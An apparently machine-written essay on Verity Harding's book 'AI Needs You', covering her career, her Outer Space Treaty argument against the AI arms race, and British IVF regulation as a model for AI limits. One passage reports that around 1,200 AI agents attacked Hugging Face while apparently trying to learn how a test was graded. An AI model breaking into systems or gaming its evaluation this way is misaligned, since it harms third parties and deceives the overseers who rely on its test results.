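# Verity Harding's talks and interviews on her book "AI Needs You"

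## Verity Harding, her book and the talks about it

Verity Harding is a British specialist in technology policy who directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at the University of Cambridge. Her first book, *AI Needs You: How We Can Change AI's Future and Save Our Own*, came out in March 2024. It tells the political history of three twentieth-century inventions: space flight, the internet, and in vitro fertilisation (IVF, the creation of an embryo outside the body to treat infertility). Harding uses these histories to argue that democratic societies can decide what artificial intelligence is for. She has continued to explain this argument in lectures, at festivals and on podcasts, as recently as June 2026.

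### From politics to DeepMind and Cambridge

Harding studied history and started out in politics, as an adviser to Nick Clegg, Britain's Deputy Prime Minister from 2010 to 2015. She talked about that job on Random but Memorable, the podcast of the password-manager company 1Password, in an interview that Marshall wrote up as *Who's responsible for AI?*. In Clegg's office she worked on contentious legislation to update the powers of the security services for the digital age. The experience persuaded her that the people who build technology and the politicians who have to regulate it knew far too little about each other's work, and that someone ought to understand both fields.

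She moved to Google, where she became head of security policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa and also ran policy for the UK and Ireland. Between her leaving government and joining the company, Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American and British electronic surveillance, so a good deal of the job consisted of explaining online privacy and civil liberties to politicians. Google meanwhile bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, and Harding got to know its co-founder Demis Hassabis. Hassabis offered her a job from a car, on the way to a flight to South Korea for the match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go. (She had been hoping for a quieter life than Google's. She didn't get one.)

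Harding was DeepMind's first global head of policy. She co-founded its research and ethics unit in 2017 and sat on an expert network on AI at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2018 and 2019, according to the University of Cambridge's *Verity Harding*. She also co-founded the Partnership on AI, an independent body in which companies, academics and campaign groups study the social effects of AI. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, credits her with "a vital role" in its creation in a testimonial on her website. She now runs a consultancy, Formation Advisory, alongside her Cambridge post. Through it she advises "the world's leading CEOs and public figures" on AI strategy, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding*.

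Harding writes about the regulation of an industry that employed her for a decade, and she earns part of her living by advising chief executives. One of the endorsements that Princeton University Press prints for *AI Needs You* (2024) comes from Clegg, her old boss, who by then was president of global affairs at Meta. Mike Scialom, reviewing the book on the readers' site Goodreads in June 2024, linked these ties to the book's omissions. He complained that a "Silicon Valley-enabled writer" passes over the subjects that would annoy technology executives, such as higher taxes on their companies or help for the workers whom AI puts out of a job.

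The charge is only partly convincing. Scialom also quotes Harding as saying of Silicon Valley, "Trust is waning. Greed is winning.", and another Goodreads reader, Susan, thought her "quite biased against the tech industry". Harding also doesn't simply repeat her former employer's views. In May 2023 Hassabis signed a public statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while Harding regards talk of extinction as a distraction. Her background probably matters most where she gives business a share in making the rules, because her former colleagues and present clients stand to gain from that.

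### The book and its four principles

Harding had finished or nearly finished the manuscript when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She told 1Password's podcast that she had little to change. The book already covered generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or sound) and the danger that faked video poses to elections. ChatGPT mainly meant that she no longer had to explain such systems from scratch. The AI in the book is therefore largely the AI of 2022, but this matters less because most of the book is about other subjects.

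The publisher brought out the hardback on 12 March 2024. The paperback of *AI Needs You* (2025) followed on 2 September 2025, with a new foreword by Harding. An opening chapter, "Shadow Self", deals with AI as a reflection of the people who make it, flaws included. Four historical chapters and a conclusion follow. Princeton University Press's description of the book names four principles that ought to guide AI, and they line up with the four historical chapters in the table of contents of Harding's *AI Needs You* (2024):

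| Principle for AI | Chapter | History |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful intent | "Peace and War" | Space exploration and the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 United Nations treaty that bars states from claiming territory in space and from placing nuclear weapons there |
| Acceptance of limits | "Science and Scrutiny" | IVF and the Warnock committee, the British government inquiry into embryo research chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock |
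| Purpose over profit | "Purpose and Profit" | The internet before the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Public trust | "Trust and Terror" | The internet after those attacks |

The histories support their principles in different ways. Harding presents space and IVF as success stories in which governments set a limit and it held. The internet's history is more mixed. Her 2026 interview for the consulting firm BCG's research institute has a segment on the internet's passage "from open ideals to commercialization and surveillance", so the case for public trust rests at least partly on an example of how a society loses it. Library Journal likewise describes the book's subject as the "handling (or mishandling)" of the three technologies, and names John F. Kennedy, Warnock and the American politician Al Gore as central figures.

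Many Goodreads readers complained that a book with AI in its title contains so little about it. One of them, Kate, called AI "an afterthought" and would have rated the same book higher under another title. The complaint is a fair description of the contents, but it is not an objection to the argument without a reason to think that the book's histories are poor guides to AI.

### The argument in four steps

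Harding summarised the book under five headings for the Next Big Idea Club, a book-subscription service. Across that summary and her interviews, her argument is roughly as follows.

1. Political choices shape technology.
2. Democracies have steered powerful technologies before.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that matter.
4. So democracies can steer AI, and they should.

Harding starts by denying that technology is neutral until somebody puts it to good or bad use. As she writes in *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, politics and culture decide whose work gets funded and how a society receives and regulates the result. Hardly anyone would dispute that politics has some influence of this kind, but her argument needs the histories to show that the influence is strong enough for different political choices to have produced a noticeably different technology.

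Jason Furman, an economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, praised the book in a Goodreads review of 5 March 2024 for its sense of the worse paths that the world did not take "because of the choices that were made". This is a claim about what would otherwise have happened, and it needs separate evidence in each history, since a treaty may forbid something that no government was about to do anyway. Susan wanted to read about cases in which governments handled a technology badly, and she has a point. Three well-chosen examples can show that democracies are able to steer a technology, but not how often they succeed when they try. Harding is also making a claim about the chances of success when she says she is "really confident that we can do it again".

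Harding's argument depends mostly on the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies. She defends it by saying that the technology industry likes to believe everything it does is happening for the first time, whereas invention is old and societies have practice at absorbing it. In the space race, she is interested in the 1967 treaty and how rivals came to sign it, not in how American satellites compared with Soviet ones. For the comparison to hold, then, AI has to raise the same sort of political problem, but it need not work like a rocket or an embryo. Rafael Angelo, another Goodreads reader, doubted that the older technologies are "even a good proxy for what's happening with AI". Furman, in a friendlier review, notes that Harding discusses the limits of each comparison as well as its relevance.

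The most obvious challenge to the resemblance between AI and Harding's three precedents is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. No satellite or embryo could have turned on the people who made it, and if AI systems could, then none of the precedents covers the most important thing about them. Harding rejects this way of thinking, along with the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. In the 1Password interview she said that she does not expect AI to cause human extinction, and that the conversation about it is "very unhelpful" because it obscures nearer problems (bias, accountability, security) and the technology's promise. But these complaints about the conversation's effects would be just as true if the danger were real, so they do not by themselves defend her use of the precedents against somebody who takes the danger seriously.

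The "should" in the conclusion also depends on a belief in democracy. If politics is going to shape AI anyway, a public that stays out of it leaves the choices to whoever funds and builds the systems. Harding says many people do stay out because they think they lack the technical knowledge to hold an opinion, and she blames "gate-keeping" within the field. She answers that technical knowledge often doesn't settle the matter. She is content to let AI recommend a television programme, for example, but would be much more nervous about an AI doctor or lawyer. Her answer works well for questions about where people want AI in their lives, but these tend to come up alongside questions about what a system can do or how it might fail, where it works less well because experts do know more.

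### A way of deciding

Furman's review describes Harding as committed to a process and "not to a specific policy". In that process, government matters, business has an essential role, both owe attention to ethics, and ordinary citizens have a part as well. Furman is not a neutral reviewer, having also written an endorsement that appears on the publisher's page, but the same reading appears elsewhere. *Review of AI Needs You* (Fernandez Rysavy, 2025), in the journal *Feminist Pedagogy*, presents the three cases as policy made by many groups in collaboration, and recommends the book to teachers as a way to study consensus-building. Less friendly readers also find a process rather than a specific policy, but count this as a fault. Angelo wanted "a stronger view" on possible solutions, and a reader called Trina had expected more on what to do about AI after the history.

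Surveillance is an exception to Harding's preference for process over policy. In a passage that Scialom quotes, she says that countries could make quick progress by "cracking down on AI-enabled surveillance". The preference also has a practical advantage that her critics don't mention. A book written mostly before ChatGPT would have dated much faster if it had proposed detailed rules for the systems of the day. But the preference also makes her argument hard to test, because somebody who accepts all four principles could still favour or oppose almost any particular bill.

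### The talks and interviews

Harding's first round of appearances accompanied the book's publication. A 33-minute interview, New Books Network's *Verity Harding, "AI Needs You"* (2024), came out on 1 March, ahead of the book. On 14 March Harding spoke at the Waterstones bookshop in Cambridge with the economist Diane Coyle, who had endorsed the book. Bennett School of Public Policy's *AI Needs You* (2024) describes an evening about how to both enable and control powerful technologies. A RamsayTalk with Diana Fox Carney, a specialist in net-zero policy, followed on 10 April. Princeton University Press (2024) addressed its audience as people whom AI scares "or even just puzzles". Harding then returned to Google, her former employer, for Talks at Google's *Verity Harding* (2024), a 32-minute session listed on 18 April. Matt Brittin, then Google's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa,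 moderated. Although Google itself builds AI, the advertised theme was that the shape of AI's future "cannot be left only to those building it".

Other hosts focused on different parts of the book. On the 29 October 2024 episode of Baratunde Thurston's video podcast, Life With Machines, Harding discussed whether people would repeat the mistakes of earlier technologies. The 1Password conversation, which took place before Clegg left Meta in early 2025, is the fullest on her career and her reasons for writing the book. Harding also appeared on DataFramed, a podcast from the training company DataCamp. At Edinburgh Science, she and Madhumita Murgia, the AI editor of the *Financial Times*, discussed topics ranging from the diagnosis of disease to the carbon cost of computing. Aiming for the Moon's *129. AI Needs You*, released on 23 July 2025, covered technology's "shadow self" and ended with advice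 for teenagers.

Harding's remaining appearances deal with geopolitics, particularly the AI arms race narrative, which describes AI as a contest between nations, above all the US and China, that one side must win. The business commentator Scott Galloway interviewed her for Prof G Media's *Conversation with Verity Harding*, subtitled "Are We in an AI Arms Race?", and they also discussed what history teaches about hype. Her website lists her September 2025 talk at the TEDAI conference in Vienna as "What the space race can teach us about AI". On 6 October she delivered a lecture in which, according to the abstract in the University of Southampton's *Annual Computer Science Regius Chair Lecture Event* (2025), she would argue that the arms race narrative "is holding us back".

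Her position on whether the narrative is accurate is less settled than that suggests. In The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI*, she allowed that there is "some truth" to it. In a 38-minute episode of the BCG Henderson Institute's *Thinkers & Ideas*, dated 9 June 2026, she put the danger differently, telling the institute's Nikolaus Lang that people are turning AI into an arms race by describing it as one. Her words "we're making it true by using the analogy" head the institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*.

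## The Outer Space Treaty against the idea of an AI arms race

Harding wants politicians to think about AI the way their predecessors thought about space in the 1960s, when the US and the Soviet Union competed hard but still agreed on limits. She thinks too many of them model it on the Cold War's nuclear arms race instead. She returned to the subject in the summer of 2026, in an essay for her Cambridge project's anthology, which Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises, and in Khalili's WIRED interview, *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (2026).

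### Why Harding rejects the nuclear comparison

Harding mainly argues that leaders who believe AI has a finish line will hurry towards it. Since nobody knows where the line is, their only rule becomes "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", as she writes in a passage that appears in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Rival governments see this and speed up too, which makes the description of AI as a race come true. Her essay calls competition between nations over AI inevitable, but she objects to the word "arms" because it changes what people will accept. If AI is an arms race, she told the BCG Henderson Institute, "then anything goes in pursuit of winning".

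She told Khalili that two groups had spread the idea. One group sincerely thought the technology was dangerous, at least in the wrong hands, and wanted democracies to control it. The other opposed regulation and found China a convenient "bogeyman". Donald Trump gave a good example of the second attitude during the 2024 campaign. In a conversation with two venture capitalists, quoted in The New York Review of Books, he said that AI was "very scary", but that if America didn't win, China would. Harding also blames the AI companies, which gain power by presenting their technology as so new and dangerous that only they can manage it.

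But the rivalry has causes besides the language. Harding treats the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as one of the moments when the idea of an arms race became accepted wisdom. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a month earlier, and China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government that can't buy the chips it wants has a reason to race, whatever metaphor its officials use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson sees two real and "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, by contrast, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI takes up only about 1% of the American defence budget, and that the military contest is over who adopts the technology best. That figure leaves out the far larger sums that private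 companies spend. Harding's claim is most plausible if it means only that talk of an arms race makes an existing rivalry worse.

Her objection to the nuclear comparison has another difficulty. Nuclear history includes the arms race, but it also includes test bans, inspections and a treaty against the spread of the weapons, and it overlaps with the history of space cooperation. Somebody who compares AI with the bomb may be arguing for the kind of agreement that Harding wants. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman suggests in his review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) that limits on weapons of mass destruction would have served her better than her own three examples, since such weapons have largely stayed unused and in the hands of states. He also discusses Waqar Zaidi's history of the failed attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control. The nuclear record can therefore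 support either optimism or pessimism about cooperation.

### Kennedy and the race to the Moon

In the book, Harding credits Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson with balancing national defence against "greater ideals of international cooperation and pacificism", which led to the 1967 treaty. Chesterman sees some "great man" history in this account. Recordings and speeches from the time suggest that Kennedy, at least, also had less lofty motives.

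In May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. On 21 November 1962 he met James Webb, the head of NASA, who wanted to treat the landing as one part of a broader space effort. On the tape of the meeting, now in the Kennedy Library, Kennedy tells Webb that everything NASA does ought to be tied to reaching the Moon before the Russians. Otherwise, he says, the government shouldn't be spending this kind of money, "because I'm not that interested in space".

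Ten months later, on 20 September 1963, Kennedy asked the United Nations General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition", and proposed that the two countries go together. He was at least partly serious. He had raised the idea with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in 1961, and on 12 November 1963 he instructed Webb to develop proposals for cooperation. He was assassinated ten days later. In December, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent, and in 1969 the Americans landed alone.

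The tape does little harm to Harding's argument. A president who cared mainly about beating the Russians still offered to share the trip, and that is a better precedent for today's politicians than the same offer from a president with a passion for international science. The tape does make the word "ideals" less apt. According to Computer Weekly, she instead credits "political pragmatism" and diplomacy in her 2026 essay, and this explanation fits the evidence better.

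The American and Soviet governments negotiated the Outer Space Treaty while both were still trying to reach the Moon first, so the 1960s don't show that governments must stop talking about a race before they can cooperate. People called it a race at the time, and the rockets were closely related to nuclear missiles. Harding could answer that the race to the Moon had a finish line, unlike AI. That difference is real, but it makes space a less useful guide to AI.

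### What the treaty bans

The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on space in December 1963. The US and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty in June 1966, and the final treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. Harding bases her argument mostly on three of its articles.

| Article | What it lays down | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|
| I | All states may explore and use space freely, and should do so for the benefit of all countries | Keeping the profits and the technology, since the article sets no formula for sharing them |
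| II | No state may acquire territory in space by claiming, using or occupying it | Working a site without owning it. American law since 2015 also lets citizens own the minerals they extract, a reading that some other states dispute |
| IV | No nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or stationed elsewhere in space. No military bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Conventional weapons in orbit, nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target, spy satellites, and weapons on the ground that can destroy satellites |

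The Soviet Union soon used the gaps. It tested a system that could send a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down on a target before the warhead had circled the Earth once. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, disclosed the system in November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, and said it didn't break the treaty.

No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit since the treaty, although the US accused Russia in 2024 of developing one for use against satellites. It is unclear how much of this restraint the treaty caused. The American government had announced in September 1962, more than four years before the signing, that it had no programme to put such weapons in orbit. Missiles on the ground and in submarines were cheaper, more accurate and easier to control than weapons in orbit. The ban on claiming territory also protected each side if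 the other reached the Moon first, and in 1967 neither knew which of them would.

The treaty was still useful because it turned a choice that either government could have reversed in private into a promise that it would have to break in public. But it shows only that rivals can agree to give up something they don't much want. Harding needs more than this if she wants governments to give up uses of AI that they value.

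### How closely AI resembles space in 1967

Chesterman quotes Harding's description of AI as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms" and calls it an exaggeration. AI already has an enormous industry, whereas space in the early 1960s had satellites and missiles but hardly any customers. The states that would have to write rules for AI also depend on that industry's products.

Ruth Aylett, reviewing the book for the Morning Star, writes that only two big powers could get into space in the 1960s and that both were relatively stable, whereas the international order today is increasingly chaotic. (France had launched a small satellite in 1965, but it could not put bombs in orbit.) How much the number of countries matters depends on what an agreement covers. Ferguson counts about a handful of companies and two superpowers in the AI races, so an agreement on the most expensive systems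 might be useful with only a few signatories, while one on software that anyone can copy would need far more.

The companies are a bigger problem than the number of states. The American and Soviet governments directed and funded their space programmes, so their promises covered nearly everything that mattered. By contrast, all but three of the dozens of significant AI models in Stanford University's index came from industry by 2022, as Chesterman notes. Space has since become a business too, and one private owner, Elon Musk, dominates it in the US. Article VI of the treaty, which receives less attention, could give Harding's case some support. It makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and supervise them. An AI treaty could copy that rule, although a government would first need the staff and the legal powers to supervise a laboratory.

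It would also need to know what was going on inside. A rocket launch is hard to hide, and other countries can track whatever reaches orbit, but they can't easily see what a satellite carries. The treaty allows visits to installations on the Moon but provides no inspections of satellites. The superpowers accepted this gap, probably because a few hidden bombs in orbit wouldn't have changed much between two countries with thousands of missiles. A similar gap could matter a great deal with AI. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the program running in it, and one of two identical buildings may be serving customers while the other is training a dangerous new model. Private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI can do and how it fails, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026).

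The comparison is weakest on what each side would give up. A country that slows its AI development may lose economic growth and military strength, and it can't be sure that its rival has slowed down too. The closest parallel to the ban on orbital bombs is probably the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As in 1967, agreement was easy because neither government was eager to do what it was ruling out, in this case handing that decision to a machine. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification, but it is a limit on AI that both main rivals endorsed, and Harding can fairly cite it as support.

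### Autonomous weapons

Harding's own use of the treaty is more ambitious. According to Aylett in the Morning Star, her book treats it as a precedent for banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners want states to ban them as they have banned biological and chemical weapons. Harding argues that if the space treaty could succeed at the height of the Cold War, such a ban can succeed now. Aylett likes her refusal to be pessimistic but notes that the US and Britain are among the states resisting a ban.

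States have discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under a convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest. Under the current mandate, a group of government experts was to draw up elements of an agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The mandate did not settle whether the agreement would be legally binding. The elements were due twelve years after the talks began, whereas the space treaty was signed less than a year after the superpowers produced their drafts.

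Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic because armies have too much to gain from them. These weapons are useful in a way that orbital bombs weren't, particularly where an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A ban would also be hard to verify, since the same drone may be legal or illegal depending on its software, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. A narrower rule, such as a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would restrict armies less but be no easier to verify.

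### Extinction risk in 2026

Harding dismisses extinction risk, which fits with her dislike of the nuclear comparison. Marshall records that at DeepMind, Harding wanted to move the conversation from AI as the Terminator to AI as a tool, though she added that its power still needs real attention.

There is little sign that she has changed her mind. When Khalili asked in June 2026 where the current course would lead, her forecast was grim but political: excessive government control, AI systems that are less safe and less beneficial, and "a lot of vassal states" that must each pick a superpower. In that interview, she neither repeated nor withdrew her dismissal of extinction.

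Other people's views have changed. Fortune (2026) reported that in August the chief AI officer of DeepMind, Harding's former employer, called the odds of human extinction from AI "not zero". In September, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, helped bring the subject to a mass audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. These figures are personal judgements that can't be checked against past cases, but they show that the worry is common among people who know the technology well.

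Some of those people have asked for restraint. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor.

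The behaviour of some AI systems also fits poorly with the picture of AI as a tool. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the evaluation group METR found in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part in an operation that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were apparently trying to learn how a test was graded. An attack on a website is a very long way from human extinction, but a tool doesn't normally break into another company on its own initiative.

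Harding's best reply is that her position already allows for this. She told 1Password's podcast that security and safety were among the realistic worries, and a government can require better containment of AI agents without taking any view on extinction. She can add that the people who warn most loudly also stand to gain from being trusted with the solution. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) similarly argues that people should take a warning from Anthropic seriously but not use it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. *AI's existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026) argues that a public which funds this technology should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that call it an existential risk. If the danger is real, a race between superpowers is among the worst ways to meet it, so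 Harding's advice to cooperate would hold even if she were wrong about extinction.

That is a good defence of her policy, but not of her claim that talk of extinction is unhelpful. The diplomatic record counts against that claim. The US and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at a British summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that senior Chinese officials have since called for measures to prevent a loss of human control. Xi closed a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 on the same theme, according to MINT Research (2026). Fear of a shared catastrophe gives rivals a reason to talk that a problem like biased hiring software does not. It worked that way in the 1960s too, when the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was followed in 1963 by the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the partial test ban and Kennedy's offer at the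 UN.

### Cooperation between states in 2026

Harding proposes a coalition of middle powers. She suggested Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK to Khalili because each has something the others need, such as Canada's minerals, India's scale or Britain's researchers. Together they would have some leverage and wouldn't have to side with Washington or Beijing. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that such countries increasingly see the need to cooperate. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Harding's colleague Turbov (2026) argues that much cooperation is already under way in scattered forums, and that people miss it because they watch only the US and China.

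The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November looks a little like her coalition. Six countries signed it, France and Canada among them, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported.

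A weak declaration can still lead to a treaty. The Outer Space Treaty grew out of the UN's principles of 1963, which had no more legal force than the Paris Call has. Unlike the Paris Call, though, those principles had the support of both superpowers from the start. A coalition of middle powers may be a sensible way for Britain or Japan to protect its interests, but it differs from the 1960s diplomacy Harding admires, in which the two rivals bargained and most other countries signed what they had agreed. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) is closer to that history. It urges Britain to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, and accepts that this needs the support of the US and China.

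In her book, Harding puts her hopes in political leadership but concedes that the will is currently missing. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. It recommends preparing for one now, with back-channels between governments like the Cold War's "red phones" and better ways for AI companies to share information with the state. Kennedy and Khrushchev commanded the missiles at issue in 1962, but in an AI crisis the people who understood what had gone wrong might well work for a private company. A hotline between presidents would be of limited use without them.

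## British IVF regulation as a model for setting limits on AI

Britain's rules on embryo research are a better test of Harding's argument than the Outer Space Treaty, which mostly ruled out things that neither superpower wanted. Many scientists wanted to do embryo research, and many politicians wanted to stop it. Harding thinks a clear limit, chosen after wide consultation, can protect innovation, because people are more willing to allow research when they know where it will stop. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, she argues that British IVF regulation became a "gold standard" by taking the technology out of politics.

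### From the first IVF birth to the Warnock report

Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived by IVF, at a hospital in Oldham on 25 July 1978. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs. Scientists hoped to study the spare ones, but no British law covered such research.

The government appointed a committee of inquiry in July 1982, and it reported in July 1984. Harding gets these dates wrong on DataFramed. The committee's chair, Mary Warnock, was a philosopher and former headmistress, as Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock* recounts. The other fifteen members included scientists and doctors as well as lawyers, a social worker and a theologian. The committee took evidence from medical bodies, churches and campaign groups, and members of the public also wrote in.

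The committee asked "how it is right to treat the human embryo" rather than trying to settle when a human life begins. It concluded that an embryo has a special status, but not the status of a child. It therefore recommended that scientists be allowed to study embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and that keeping one for longer be a crime.

The committee's members disagreed most about embryo research, according to The Biomedical Scientist's *When are we human*. Three of the sixteen opposed all of it, and another four opposed creating embryos specially for research, so the committee approved that practice by nine to seven.

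### The attempt to ban embryo research

The report didn't reassure Parliament. In February 1985, seven months after it came out, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have outlawed embryo research and allowed doctors to create an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. The bill ran out of time and failed, partly because the Labour MP Dennis Skinner used up one of its last days by starting a debate about a by-election.

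Scientists and patients spent the next five years changing MPs' minds. They founded a campaign group, Progress, which argued that the research would help infertile couples and prevent genetic disease. In 1985, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing authority. It had no legal powers, but researchers had good reason to obey it because a scandal could easily have revived the ban.

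When the government finally brought in its own bill, it let Parliament choose between a ban and the 14-day rule. The parties allowed their members a free vote. The Lords chose the rule by 234 to 80 and the Commons by 364 to 193. Days before the Commons vote in April 1990, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos screened for genetic disease, which may have helped the rule pass.

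The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. It requires researchers to stop work on an embryo at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, as Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* explains. The primitive streak is a band of cells that marks where the body's head-to-tail axis will form. The Act also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license and inspect clinics and research projects. Its chair can't be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and fewer than half of its members can be either.

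This history supports Harding's claim, though winning people's trust took more than consultation. The Commons had a majority for a ban in 1985, but by 1990 a majority supported regulated research. The 14-day rule gave wavering MPs something to vote for, and without it there would probably have been much less research. This is stronger evidence of what would have happened without the limit than the space treaty offers.

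The rule also took much of the party politics out of the subject. Ruth Aylett, in the Morning Star, credits Warnock with achieving this during the culture wars of the 1980s. She contrasts Britain with the United States, where she says Republicans are trying to ban IVF. She exaggerates, but American patients do have less certainty. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law. Several clinics stopped treating patients until the state's Republican legislature gave them legal protection the following month.

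### Why fourteen days?

The obvious objection to the 14-day rule is that nothing morally decisive happens to an embryo on its fourteenth day. Defenders point out that an embryo can still split into identical twins until about then, so it is not yet clearly one individual. Progress Educational Trust's *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos* calls this an odd basis for such an important rule, since no embryo in a laboratory will become an individual. The first sign of the nervous system is the neural groove, which appears around day 17, though many people assume it is the primitive streak.

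Baker Institute (2022) traces the number to a 1979 US government report that proposed the same limit, so it did not come from Warnock. American scientists have used the limit as a guide ever since, although Congress never made it law.

Warnock's committee admitted that biology supplied no single point at which research should stop. It chose one anyway because "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". This was a good decision, since voting ages are arbitrary in the same way and few people think a country should do without one. An inspector can also check a limit set in days without settling a philosophical question.

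The choice of day 14 is also good evidence for Harding's claim that technical knowledge alone can't settle which uses of a technology are acceptable. The British Medical Association recommended 14 days to the committee and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists preferred 17, although they did not disagree about embryology. Still, the committee's lay members would have had trouble choosing a sensible limit without embryologists to tell them what happens on each day.

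The 14-day limit on embryo research is under debate again. For decades no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for nearly two weeks. In 2016 two teams reached day 12 or 13, and scientists began to ask for a longer limit. The HFEA has recommended 28 days, and in December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended 30. Parliament would have to amend the Act to adopt either limit.

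Researchers and ethicists disagree about how to interpret this. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Norah Fogarty of King's College London calls the limit "an ethical question for society, not a scientific one" and praises the Nuffield Council for consulting the public, including at a citizens' summit of 110 people. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, points out that the public learns about the likely benefits only from scientists, who stand to gain. She also doubts that the rule was ever a moral constraint, since it forbade something that nobody could do.

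Smajdor's account of the history is right, and it weakens the comparison with AI. For more than thirty years the limit hardly restricted British scientists' work. Since 2016 it has held back some of their research, but they have obeyed it, so it is more than a symbol. Her point about information applies even more strongly to AI, because people who want a say in what AI is for learn what it can do largely from the companies that sell it.

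### Did the limit help British science?

Harding's claim about innovation is easiest to defend for embryo research itself. Germany banned such research the same year Britain allowed it. British scientists could go on to develop mitochondrial donation, which uses part of a donor's egg to stop a mother from passing on certain genetic diseases. Parliament legalised the treatment in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025. This probably would not have happened without a regulator, the HFEA, that MPs already trusted. Robin Lovell-Badge, a researcher at the Francis Crick Institute, told the Science Media Centre that Britain was fortunate to have the HFEA.

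The 14-day rule probably saved one controversial field from a ban, but there is much less reason to credit it with the success of Britain's life sciences as a whole. Britain was strong in biology long before 1990. Scientists in Cambridge worked out the structure of DNA in 1953 and a way of making identical antibodies in bulk in 1975, and the first IVF birth also came before any of the rules. The United States never put the 14-day rule into law, and since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, yet the American biotechnology industry is far bigger than Britain's.

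This suggests that limits on AI help innovation mainly when the public might otherwise demand harsher ones. AI companies that expect no serious restrictions have less to gain from accepting limits.

### Live facial recognition

Harding suggests setting a limit on live facial recognition, AI software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. The EU and Britain have dealt with it differently, and neither has a rule as simple as Warnock's.

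| | Embryo research in the UK | Live facial recognition in the EU | Live facial recognition in the UK (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is off limits | Keeping an embryo beyond 14 days or the primitive streak | Police use in public places, with three exceptions | Police use that is not "intelligence led and proportionate" |
| Who checks | The HFEA licenses each project in advance | A court or independent authority approves each use, normally in advance | A new watchdog monitors police forces |
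| What happens to offenders | Up to ten years in prison | Fines, although each country decides whether public bodies have to pay them | A court injunction in extreme cases |

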